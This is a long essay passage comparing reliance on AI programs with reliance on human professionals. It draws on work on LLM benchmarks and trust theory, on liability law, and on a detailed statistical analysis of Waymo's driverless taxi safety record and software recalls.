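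Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, give a related account of why exams work for people. People could misunderstand a concept in countless ways, but they do so in only a few. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a teacher can discover the mistake with one question. Mancoridis and colleagues call a set of questions a keystone if no one who misunderstands the concept in a human way could answer all of them correctly. If an AI system can misunderstand the concept in ways that people never do, it may answer the whole keystone correctly without understanding the concept.

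"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports a test of whether seven language models could apply concepts they could define, using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still got about 28% of yes-or-no questions about examples wrong, where guessing would get half wrong, and they failed about 40% of the time when asked to produce or edit an example.

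These results come from models such as GPT-4o, and newer models probably do better. The framework also assumes that people who can define a concept can use it, which many teachers would dispute. But the problem remains. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports that models with strong results on established benchmarks had difficulty with tasks in invented languages, and takes this as a sign that some benchmarks do not measure the abilities people associate with them.

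AI models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, partly because newer models are better at nearly everything. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that a single factor explained 90% of the variation between 19 models on five benchmarks, compared with the 40 to 60% typical for people on mental tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. The pattern may be weakening. Krakauer's figure for a set of four benchmarks fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024, though the later group had only four models.

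Such correlations are between benchmarks, but a passenger or a client needs to know about performance at work. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 38.2% reused human exams or other existing material. An exam that forbids calculators, for example, uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it does not show how well the model handles harder numbers. The obvious remedy is to test the job itself. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) describes research in which, in most comparisons, tests for particular occupations predicted results on realistic work tasks at least as well as general benchmarks did.

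Passing a bar exam is better evidence of reliability in a person than in an AI program. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored in about the top tenth of candidates on a simulated US bar exam. The researcher Eric Martínez later estimated that among people who had passed, it would have ranked slightly below the middle overall and in the bottom sixth on the essays. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) warns that it is easy to overstate claims that a model has "passed". But even an undisputed pass wouldn't show that a model can be relied on not to invent court cases. Examiners don't check for this, because people who know enough law to pass seldom do it. Chatbots have embarrassed many lawyers by doing so. In 2023 a judge in New York imposed a $5,000 fine on two lawyers and their firm for filing a brief with cases that ChatGPT had made up.

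A short exam is informative about a person because of what we already know about people, and that knowledge does not carry over to a program. But we can learn about a program from the record of its other copies. Two copies of the same version are far more alike than any two drivers, so a record from a thousand taxis running one version is evidence about the next taxi that runs it. A passenger has no comparable evidence about her human driver, because she knows only how drivers perform on average.

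### Knowing when to ignore a rule

Parnas gave another reason to distinguish people from programs in a 2017 column for Communications of the ACM, *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. He did not object to people using rules of thumb, because most people won't follow a rule when it recommends something stupid, whereas a computer carries out its program regardless. He therefore wanted such rules in programs only where a bad rule does little harm, such as choosing between several acceptable solutions or speeding up a search. Otherwise, he thought a program should demonstrably behave correctly in every situation that might arise.

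In effect, Parnas treated common sense as a substitute for verification. Thompson explained how the substitute works. A thermostat needs only the temperature, because almost nothing else affects whether the heating should be on. In more complicated tasks, something that is normally irrelevant may suddenly matter, and a person can take it into account. In 1960 an American early-warning system, working as specified, reported a missile attack because its radar had picked up echoes from the rising moon. Officers doubted the warning partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York, a fact that no engineer would have thought to include in the specification.

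In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, then began to pull over, as it was supposed to do after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is a sensible rule, but almost any human driver would have known not to follow it in this case.

But people don't always have the common sense that Parnas attributed to them. In 2012 three Japanese students in Australia followed their satellite navigation across mudflats towards an island until their car got stuck in the rising tide. And not all programs follow simple rules in the way he had in mind. A trained network has no list of rules, and a language model can recognise many absurd instructions, even if it sometimes misses one that a child would notice. A company can also have people watch the cars from a distance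 and supply common sense when there is time. Thompson warned that this is harder than it sounds, because someone who only presses a button when a light comes on isn't supervising.

Common sense, whatever its source, matters to a passenger because it prevents accidents. A program that lacks it will have accidents on its record, and a program with a good enough record either has some common sense or drives safely without it. Parnas's argument still holds for dangers so rare that they are not yet in the record, because people have good reason to expect a human driver to do something sensible in a situation that no driver has ever met.

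### Sharing the danger

A taxi driver who crashes may die along with her passenger. This gives her a strong reason to be careful, and her willingness to drive suggests that she doesn't expect to crash. A program that drives a taxi has no life to lose, and its owner may lose the car but isn't riding in it.

Shared danger is a weaker reason for relying on people than it first appears, because most professionals don't share the danger they create. A surgeon won't bleed to death from her own mistake, yet people rely on surgeons with much more at stake than in a taxi. Even a driver shares the danger only with the people in her car, because she is much safer than a pedestrian in front of it. Fear of death also doesn't always stop professionals from endangering others. In March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner, who had hidden his mental illness from his employer, deliberately flew the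 plane into a mountain in the French Alps, killing himself and the 149 others on board.

Fear of a crash is useful because people get bored, tired and impatient, and need a reason to keep their eyes on the road. A driving program doesn't need such a reason, since it processes camera images equally thoroughly at any hour. But the people who build the program and decide when it is ready do need a motive to be careful. A company could require its directors to ride in its taxis every day, which would show that they were willing to take the risk. However, a few rides would reveal little about very rare failures, and the directors might be overconfident. The threat of losing money and their jobs applies to them continually, whether or not they ride in the taxis.

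### Someone to blame

If a driver carelessly causes a crash, her passenger can blame and sue her, and the authorities can take away her licence. Moor saw this as the real difference between people and computers. "One cannot sue a computer," he wrote, and he concluded that people remain responsible for asking how competent a computer is and why they should use it instead of a person. Thompson thought that a judge's sense of responsibility also improves her decisions, because she tempers justice with mercy when she recognizes what she shares with the people in front of her.

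Answerability also separates trust from reliance. In her 1986 paper "Trust and Antitrust", Annette Baier argued that people who trust others count on their goodwill, and feel betrayed, not just disappointed, if let down. Shoppers who assume that nobody has poisoned the food because security guards would catch the poisoner are relying on other people's fear of being caught rather than trusting them. By this standard, many taxi rides involve little trust, because the passenger has just met the driver and knows little about her goodwill except that she has no obvious reason to wish him harm.

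The political scientist Russell Hardin thought I trust you when I believe you have an interest in taking my interests seriously, typically because you want our relationship to continue. This account fits a family doctor better than an airport taxi driver, who will probably never see the passenger again. App ratings give the driver a similar incentive, since a passenger who won't return can still affect whether other people choose that driver.

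Katherine Hawley holds that trusting someone to do something means believing that she has a commitment to do it and relying on her to keep that commitment. This account fits professionals best. A taxi driver who accepts a passenger commits herself to driving carefully, whether or not she likes him or will ever see him again. The account also explains why distrusting someone is more than not relying on her. I don't rely on my neighbour to cook my dinner, but I don't distrust her either, because she never agreed to cook it.

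A program has no goodwill and no interest in keeping customers, and it is hard to see how it could make a commitment. The company behind it can make commitments and wants customers to come back. On Hawley's account, a passenger in a driverless taxi may therefore trust the company to provide a safe car while merely relying on the program.

### Whether anyone can trust a program

In 2020, Mark Ryan argued that AI is not the kind of thing people can trust, because it has no feelings towards them and cannot be held responsible for what it does. In his view, the only account of trust that fits AI is based purely on predicting its behaviour, and he regarded that as a kind of reliance. He also worried that talk of trustworthy AI diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it.

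Some philosophers of medicine disagreed with Ryan. Georg Starke and colleagues argued in 2022 that doctors can usefully treat a medical AI system as if it had intentions, and that this allows for trust in it. Philip Nickel proposed that year that a doctor trusts an AI system when she gives it discretion over part of a decision and thinks it ought to meet certain expectations. Defenders of Ryan can reply that a doctor may have the same expectations of a thermometer, and that if it fails to meet them, she has a complaint only against its manufacturer.

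The dispute is partly about whether a computer could ever deserve blame. *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, an essay published by Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, starts from the idea that holding someone responsible means having attitudes such as resentment or gratitude towards her. Resentment makes sense if a person punches me but not if my cat bites me. According to the essay, computers are like the cat and always will be, so nobody would be responsible for a truly original decision by a computer. The claim about all future computers is much harder to support than the claim about present ones. Even if no one deserves blame for a particular decision, the company can still deserve blame for putting the computer in charge.

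C. Thi Nguyen describes trust differently, as an unquestioning attitude. A climber who trusts her rope has stopped asking whether it will hold. People can trust a program in this sense, and a passenger who reads a novel in a driverless taxi is probably doing so. This attitude is convenient but risky. Parnas thought that AI programs that almost always work are dangerous because people learn to depend on them and may not notice when they fail. Moor likewise complained that people accept a decision because "the computer says so". His example was a company that attributes a 20% layoff to a computer when the computer only found the 20% of employees with the least seniority.

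Cherniak asked whether people could rationally *rely* on a program, so a passenger doesn't have to settle this dispute before she gets in. If she arrives safely, the program has met her need, whether or not it was a fit object of trust. But answerability still affects how much she should rely on it, because it gives someone a reason to prevent failures and reduces her loss if one happens by requiring someone to compensate her. Both are possible without blaming the program if the law makes someone else pay.

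### Who pays when a program fails

In American law, a seller normally makes an implied promise that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. Cherniak noticed that software sellers used disclaimers to cancel this promise, offering programs "as is" so that the buyer bore the cost of bugs. He took the disclaimers as a sign of how hard it is to debug even small programs, and noted that some states did not allow them.

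In the European Union, manufacturers will soon be unable to use contracts to limit their liability to people injured by defective products. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, and DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* (2024) points out that developers of AI systems count as manufacturers. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect.

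The rules on evidence matter most for programs that nobody understands. An injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. But if she shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm, the court must presume a defect. If a self-driving taxi hits a wall on a dry, empty road, she doesn't have to find the fault among a billion numerical weights. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for her to prove the defect, its causal role, or both, the court must presume what she can't prove once she shows that it is likely. The manufacturer may try to rebut either presumption.

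The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not purely financial losses. Someone who loses her savings by following a program's investment advice would need another legal basis for a claim, whereas she can usually sue a careless human adviser. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

Another exception, which bears on Cherniak's argument, protects a manufacturer that proves scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The manufacturer would have to show this about the particular bug that caused the harm, not just that nobody can find all the bugs in a large program. Almost any bug will appear if a tester tries the right input, so the outcome will depend largely on whether courts ask if someone could have found the bug in principle or with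 a realistic amount of testing. If they choose realistic testing, victims of the rarest failures, which no company can test for, may receive nothing.

The answer may also depend on the country. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's summer survey, Finland will continue to reject this defence, while Germany keeps it for most products. Less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law, and twelve other countries had drafts.

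In the United States, liability depends mostly on state law, and courts are still working out how it applies to AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies over her son's suicide. The judge treated the company's app as a product for the claims about its design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial. In August 2025 a jury in Miami found Tesla one third responsible for a crash in which a car using its Autopilot system killed a young woman. The jury assigned the rest of the responsibility to the driver, who had bent down to look for his phone. It awarded about $243 million against Tesla, including $200 million in punitive damages, and Tesla said it would appeal.

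A court is unlikely to let a company shift the blame to an AI program. In 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot had given a grieving customer wrong information about refunds, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Canadian tribunal rejected the idea and ordered the airline to pay the customer.

Compensation also requires someone with enough money to pay it, usually an insurer, and some insurers are reluctant to cover AI. In January 2026 Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability insurance. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a broader clause for some other policies, excluding almost any use of AI. Insurers can cope with many unrelated accidents, but a single defect in an AI program might cause thousands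 of claims at once, which has no real equivalent among human drivers.

An insurer may exclude these programs simply because it has too little data to set a price, so the exclusions don't prove that the programs are dangerous. When an insurer does offer cover, the price is a useful estimate of the risk, because the insurer will lose money if the estimate is too low. Driverless taxis are in a better position than chatbots here. California, for example, requires companies that test driverless cars to show that they can pay $5 million in damages, far more than most human drivers could pay.

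A company can be more answerable than a driver because it has more money and a regulator can take every copy of its program off the road at once by withdrawing its permit. But it is harder to find an individual who deserves the blame, and perhaps no employee would feel as a driver would after killing someone. Liability insurance already weakens the financial threat to human professionals, since a doctor seldom pays damages herself, but it doesn't protect her from guilt or from losing her licence.

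### Drink, fatigue, fraud and assault

The comparison so far has covered only honest mistakes, but some human drivers are drunk or tired. In 2023, NHTSA counted 12,429 deaths in crashes involving a driver over the usual American alcohol limit, 30% of all road deaths. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety estimated that drowsy drivers were involved in 17.6% of fatal crashes between 2017 and 2021. These figures are for all drivers, and professionals presumably drive drunk less often, but long shifts are part of their job. Uber makes its American drivers log off for six hours after twelve hours of driving, though a driver who needs the money can continue on another company's app.

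Drivers can also cheat their passengers, who often have no way of knowing. For a study published in 2013, Loukas Balafoutas and colleagues sent researchers on 348 taxi rides in Athens. Some pretended to be locals, some Greeks from elsewhere and some foreigners. Drivers took longer detours with passengers who seemed not to know the city, and were more likely to add invented charges to the bills of those who seemed foreign.

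Sexual assault is a far greater risk than death. Uber's safety reports for the United States list 12,522 reported serious sexual assaults between 2017 and 2022, ranging from unwanted kissing to rape. Uber's drivers made about 6.3 billion trips in those years, so there was one report for every 500,000 trips. The accused was a driver in 54% of cases in the first two years. If that share is typical, about one trip in 930,000 led to a report against the driver. The chance of a death on a five-mile ride is about one in 18 million, so a passenger was nearly twenty times as likely to report that her driver had assaulted her. Not every report is true, but many victims never report an assault. In 2025 the New York Times found that Uber had received 400,181 reports of sexual assault or misconduct over the same period. Uber said about three quarters of them were about less serious matters, such as flirting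 or comments about someone's appearance.

Removing the driver also protects drivers, because passengers were the accused in most of the other reports. It does not protect passengers from people outside the car. Men have blocked driverless taxis in San Francisco to harass women inside, and a human driver might have driven off or helped. Having no driver also does not prevent fraud by the company, which could program its whole fleet to take longer routes, though its code would contain evidence of this.

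A one-in-930,000 chance of a reported assault is no reason to refuse every taxi, so these figures don't refute premise 5. But the premise holds because people know roughly how often drivers harm passengers and consider that rate low enough, not because anyone has examined the particular driver who turns up. Relying on a program can be justified in the same way once it has driven far enough for people to know roughly how often it causes harm.

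## Driverless taxis compared with human drivers

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to cities including San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its program only drives, and only within its operating domain, meaning the places, times and conditions in which the company lets it work. Cherniak asked about a fully intelligent program, so Waymo's record tests his example but not his general question. A bad record would be a bad sign for any more ambitious program, but a good record may owe a lot to the narrowness of the job.

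When a car encounters something unusual, the program can request information about the car's surroundings from a person in a remote centre. Waymo says this is partly why it has been able to expand safely. The safety record therefore reflects the work of both the program and these people. This makes no difference to a passenger, as long as the people are still there when she rides.

### Deciding what counts as a crash

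The best independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that American car insurers fund. Its study *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared the crashes of Waymo's driverless cars from 2021 to 2024 with those of human drivers in the same areas.

Most of the work in comparing driverless taxis with human drivers went into deciding which crashes to count. At the time, companies had to tell NHTSA about almost any contact between a self-driving car and something else. One report concerned a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park. Human drivers report far fewer of their crashes. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), around half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries are never reported to the police, so comparing the raw counts would make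 the program look much worse than it is.

The researchers reduced 1,692 records from all companies, many of them duplicates, to 977 incidents. They dropped 239 that happened off public roads, were not crashes or involved a car that a person was driving, and two that had no usable description. For each of the remaining 736, they read the description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police, leaving aside the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side. They accepted any answer that two of the three researchers agreed on, and all three discussed the other cases. They answered "yes" for 80 incidents and "maybe" for 79, and counted both. Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver, which had covered about 50 million miles.

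| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 million | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 million | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 million | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 million | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |
| All four | 64 | 50.0 million | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

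The 95% confidence interval for the overall difference puts Waymo's crash rate 60% to 75% below the human rate. The Austin figure is very weak evidence because the distance driven there was so short. Human drivers would have had about two crashes over that distance, and Waymo had two. With one crash fewer, Waymo's rate there would have been 48% lower than the human rate.

The result may be unreliable because it depends on the judgement of three people reading short and often censored descriptions. Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 372 of the 736 incidents, and the researchers set aside 308 of those as too minor. If they had counted all 372, Waymo's rate would have been 7.4 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate. But Waymo's rate would match the human rate only if they had wrongly set aside 139 of the 308. I find this hard to believe, especially since the reports mentioned police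 involvement in only 16% of the incidents the researchers coded "no", compared with 68% of those coded "yes".

The study's finding that Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile overstates how well the program protects passengers, because 31 of the 64 cars had nobody inside who could get hurt. Crashes damaged only property 81% of the time when the car was empty and 55% of the time when it was occupied. A fair comparison would use only miles driven with a passenger, but Waymo does not publish those separately.

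The study also includes too few crashes to draw many conclusions about particular groups. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did. They had three crashes with cyclists, slightly more per mile than human drivers. The confidence interval for that comparison runs from 62% fewer to almost four times as many, so it is unclear from these numbers whether the program is better or worse for cyclists.

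### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes a much larger data set, which covered 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. The company counts crashes regardless of fault and compares its total with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
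| An airbag inflates in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 43 | 8 | 82% |

If these figures are right, the taxis are much safer for cyclists too. Waymo has an interest in the result, but it takes its crash counts from the reports it must file with NHTSA, publishes the data for others to check, and has described its methods in peer-reviewed journals.

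Calculating the crash rate for human drivers involves more choices. Waymo starts with police records and mileage for the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. It also assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported, which raises their injury crash rate by 47%. Without this assumption, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

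The weighting by place can matter even more. For San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues found only 1.27 for the whole urban area, which includes Oakland and other places where Waymo's cars hardly went. Adding the same allowance for unreported crashes brings their figure to about 1.9. Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.67 would be 64% lower than that, not 90%. Waymo has a good argument for its weighting, because everyone crashes more often on dense city streets. Still, a large part of the claimed advantage in San Francisco comes from the choice of streets for the human benchmark, which the headline percentage does not show.

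Crashes in which an airbag inflates are a useful check because counting them doesn't require anyone to judge how badly someone was hurt or whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Airbags also inflate whether or not anyone is in the Waymo car. Waymo makes no correction for unreported crashes in this category, and the reduction compared with human drivers is still 82%.

Some critics don't dispute these numbers but think they leave out too much. Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reports that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars drive only on city roads the company has mapped in advance. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, adds that even if the technology turns out to be safer, there are many better ways to prevent road deaths. That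 may be true, but it is an argument about how to spend money and attention, and it gives the passenger no reason to prefer the human driver.

The engineer Philip Koopman, who specialises in self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, and the law professor William Widen argued in 2024 that a lower average rate of harm is not enough to make a self-driving car safe. The car must also not drive in ways that we would call negligent in a person, and it must not shift risk onto vulnerable people. On this view, a car that drives past a stopped school bus has done something unacceptable even if its maker's other cars have avoided a thousand crashes. Averages also hide changes over time. Waymo's figures pool every version of its software since the service began, so a bug introduced in last month's update would barely affect them.

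### Which human driver to use

Both comparisons use the average for human drivers, which includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. That average is the right benchmark for judging whether replacing today's human drivers with the program makes roads safer. It is less helpful to a passenger choosing a taxi, whose alternative is a professional driver who is probably sober.

A stricter benchmark is a driver who is always attentive. Waymo simulates such a driver, which it calls "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". It applied this benchmark after one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries. The crash led to an NHTSA investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). Waymo said its car had braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6, and that according to its model, a fully attentive human would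 have hit the child at about 14. This is a sensible way to examine a single crash, but it depends on the company's model. Nobody can turn this comparison into a crash rate, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while fully attentive.

The closest benchmark to Cherniak's taxi driver is a driver for a ride-hailing service such as Uber. In 2023 Carol Flannagan and colleagues at the University of Michigan used recorded trips to estimate that such drivers in San Francisco had about 65 crashes per million miles. That is sixteen times the 4.06 in the IIHS study, but it includes light contacts that nobody would report to the police. A closer match for Waymo is the rate of 7.4 incidents per million miles that includes every scrape. This looks like a large advantage for Waymo, but the exact ratio is unreliable because the two counts define a contact differently and cover different roads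 and years. Waymo notes that there are no public figures for taxi or ride-hailing drivers across the range of injuries it reports.

Without such figures, we can ask how good a professional would have to be to match the program. She would need less than a third as many crashes as an average driver on the IIHS figures, and less than a fifth on Waymo's figures for injuries. Sobriety alone would not be enough, because only 30% of crash deaths involve a drunk driver, and drink plays a smaller part in minor crashes. A newer car would not be enough either. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than human drivers of recent models. Some professionals may be good enough, but a passenger who hails a taxi can't choose them.

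### What the number of deaths shows

Under the failure-free test, a program must drive 272 million miles without a death to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers were in 2025. Waymo had driven almost exactly that distance by June 2026, but people have died in crashes involving its cars.

At least two such crashes are publicly known. In January 2025 a speeding Tesla ran into cars waiting at a traffic light in San Francisco, one of which was an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, next to Phoenix, ran into the back of a Waymo that was letting a pedestrian cross, and another vehicle then hit him and drove off. Waymo does not publish a separate count of deaths, but it reports about one crash with a serious injury or a death in Phoenix, two in San Francisco and none in its other cities. There was therefore at most one more fatal crash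 by June 2026, apart from any for which Waymo had not yet obtained a police report.

With two deaths, the same test would require 572 million miles. A fleet with the national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles would average three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven, and would have two or fewer about 43% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for Waymo's rate runs from about 0.09 to 2.7 deaths per 100 million miles, or from about a twelfth of the national rate to more than twice that rate.

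The national rate is not quite the right comparison, however, because it counts each death once, even if several vehicles were in the crash, whereas Waymo's total includes every fatal crash in which one of its cars was touched. The national rate also covers country roads and freeways. The tables in Teoh and colleagues allow a closer comparison. They list 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles of city driving without freeways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would be expected to have been in six fatal crashes. The chance of two or fewer would be about 6%, and of three or fewer about 15%. These figures favour the program but don't meet the usual 5% standard, and the two sets of data cover slightly different mixes of cities and years. Waymo says that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

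Going by public reports, the program seems to have caused no deaths, since in both fatal crashes other people ran into its cars. By the rule of three, a record of no such deaths in 271 million miles shows only that the program causes fewer than about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. Human drivers' overall rate is also about 1.1, including deaths for which the driver was not to blame.

The fleet will fairly soon have driven enough miles to answer the question. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) puts the total at just over 220 million miles at the end of March, so the fleet was covering about 50 million every three months. In the meantime, the best evidence about deaths is indirect. Crashes that cause serious injuries resemble fatal crashes more than minor ones do, and Waymo has had about 3 of them where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo also simulated real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona.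 Its program avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The second result is more impressive, because almost any sober, law-abiding driver would avoid starting a crash by speeding or running a red light.

### Other companies

None of this applies to driverless taxis in general. American companies must report their crashes but not their mileage, and Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* describes Waymo as the only major operator that publishes its driverless miles. The IIHS researchers found that Cruise, whose driverless service ended in October 2023, had 50 crashes serious enough to report to the police, and Amazon's Zoox had 10. Without the mileage, nobody outside the companies can tell whether these numbers are good or bad. The companies may differ, since the researchers judged 35% of Cruise's reported incidents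 serious enough to report to the police, compared with 18% of Waymo's, though the two companies operated in partly different places.

Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, after the period of the study. An employee supervised from inside each car, which makes Tesla's early record harder to interpret. In China, Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide run driverless taxis in several cities, but there is no public record of their crashes and miles that outsiders can check, as there is for Waymo. A passenger therefore has far weaker grounds for relying on any of these cars than on a Waymo, even if they are just as safe.

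### Stopping for school buses

Under Premise 3, relying on a buggy program can also be rational if someone quarantines the bad cases. Waymo has publicly dealt with two well-documented bugs, which show how well quarantine works for a taxi.

American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends a stop sign, because children may be about to cross the road. In the autumn of 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped or slowed down and then drove on while the sign was still out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that Waymo had to fill in, explains why. The program had a feature that made a car move if it was blocking a bus or another priority vehicle. This feature had caused no trouble until the release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the program predicted what other road users were about to do. After that, the program sometimes wrongly classified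 a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and moved the car.

This is the kind of failure Cherniak expected in a connected system. The feature looked sensible, and presumably so did the new prediction method, but the combination caused trouble in a situation that neither change was meant to address.

The first known case of a Waymo car illegally passing a school bus was on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company corrected the software in all its cars between 5 and 17 November. By then it had received 12 traffic citations, but no car had hit anyone. In December it recalled 3,067 vehicles, which was mainly paperwork because it had already replaced the software. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers.

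But the violations continued. The Austin school district had recorded 19 by 24 November, when Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to the company. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the count had reached 24 by mid-January. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, opened an investigation that covers incidents on 12 and 14 January, the second of which involved a bus on a route for children with special needs. In November 2026 NHTSA opened another inquiry, called a recall query, into whether the correction had failed. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, says that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the remedy.

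The school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads on school days while buses were picking up and dropping off children. This would have worked without anyone understanding the bug, though Waymo would have lost some business during busy hours. Waymo relied on the repair instead, and the district was still repeating its request in January. Once the first repair had failed to end the violations, the case for agreeing to the request was strong, because the cost was known and modest, while nobody could say how likely the next repair was to succeed.

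School transport officials estimate that human drivers in America also illegally pass stopped school buses tens of millions of times a year. Waymo may well be right that its cars do better, but to compare them we need to know how many stopped buses its cars encounter, as well as how many they pass illegally. By the rule of three, the cars would have to encounter about 3,000 stopped buses without a violation to show that they illegally pass fewer than one in 1,000.

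### Driving into closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that on one day the following April, five cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway roadworks, as another car had done eight days earlier. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars handled closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco area drove between the cones into lanes where people were working. In some cases the program had failed to recognise the roadworks, and in others it had put too much weight on avoiding a different hazard.

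CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* quotes a passenger, Elliot Slade, whose car sped up among the construction signs with police chasing it. He thought he and his fiancée were about to die. A passenger can easily recognise this kind of failure but can do very little about it.

The company stopped freeway trips again, recalled 3,871 vehicles and installed new software in the second half of June. With the update, the cars were meant to recognise roadworks better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow down if they might be driving through them. The company began resuming freeway trips on 25 June.

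Waymo's taxis had problems again in the autumn. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which summarises the company's filing for recall 26E086, counts eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. One car tried to pass a police car during a traffic break, in which police weave across all the lanes to hold back traffic. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, remembers that his first traffic break confused him, but he naturally stayed behind the police car. According to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the taxis an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned them from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway trips throughout the country and filed the recall on 19 November. Nobody had been hurt, and as of 20 November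 the company was still working on a remedy.

It isn't clear whether the June repair failed or the cars have a different bug with similar effects. If the problem is in how a trained network recognizes cones and signs, there may be no definite answer to whether this is one bug or two. The public can observe that the company twice believed it had dealt with closed lanes on freeways, and that its cars then drove into more of them.

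The freeway case shows a quarantine that works, although a crude one. The remedy for the Pentium chip could single out the dangerous divisions, but Waymo can't list the closed lanes that its program will misread. After the incidents in April, it adopted measures aimed at closures, but seven cars still drove into closed lanes in May. Waymo has therefore had to stop using all freeways, even though the great majority of trips would have gone well. This boundary is easy to enforce because a car can always detect whether it is on a freeway.

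Waymo used a similar method for flooded roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that on faster roads, Waymo's cars might slow down for deep water but not stop. NHTSA's reply notes that Waymo restricted driving in bad weather and changed its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy.

Other bad cases have no such boundary. The second recall of 19 November concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. In May 2026 an officer signalled to a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then hid him from view, the junction looked clear, and the car moved off and hit another vehicle. A human driver would have remembered that the officer was still there. Waymo cannot map in advance where police will direct traffic, so it could only try to correct the program. It says that it finished doing so on 6 November.

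### Safer on average, with bugs that remain

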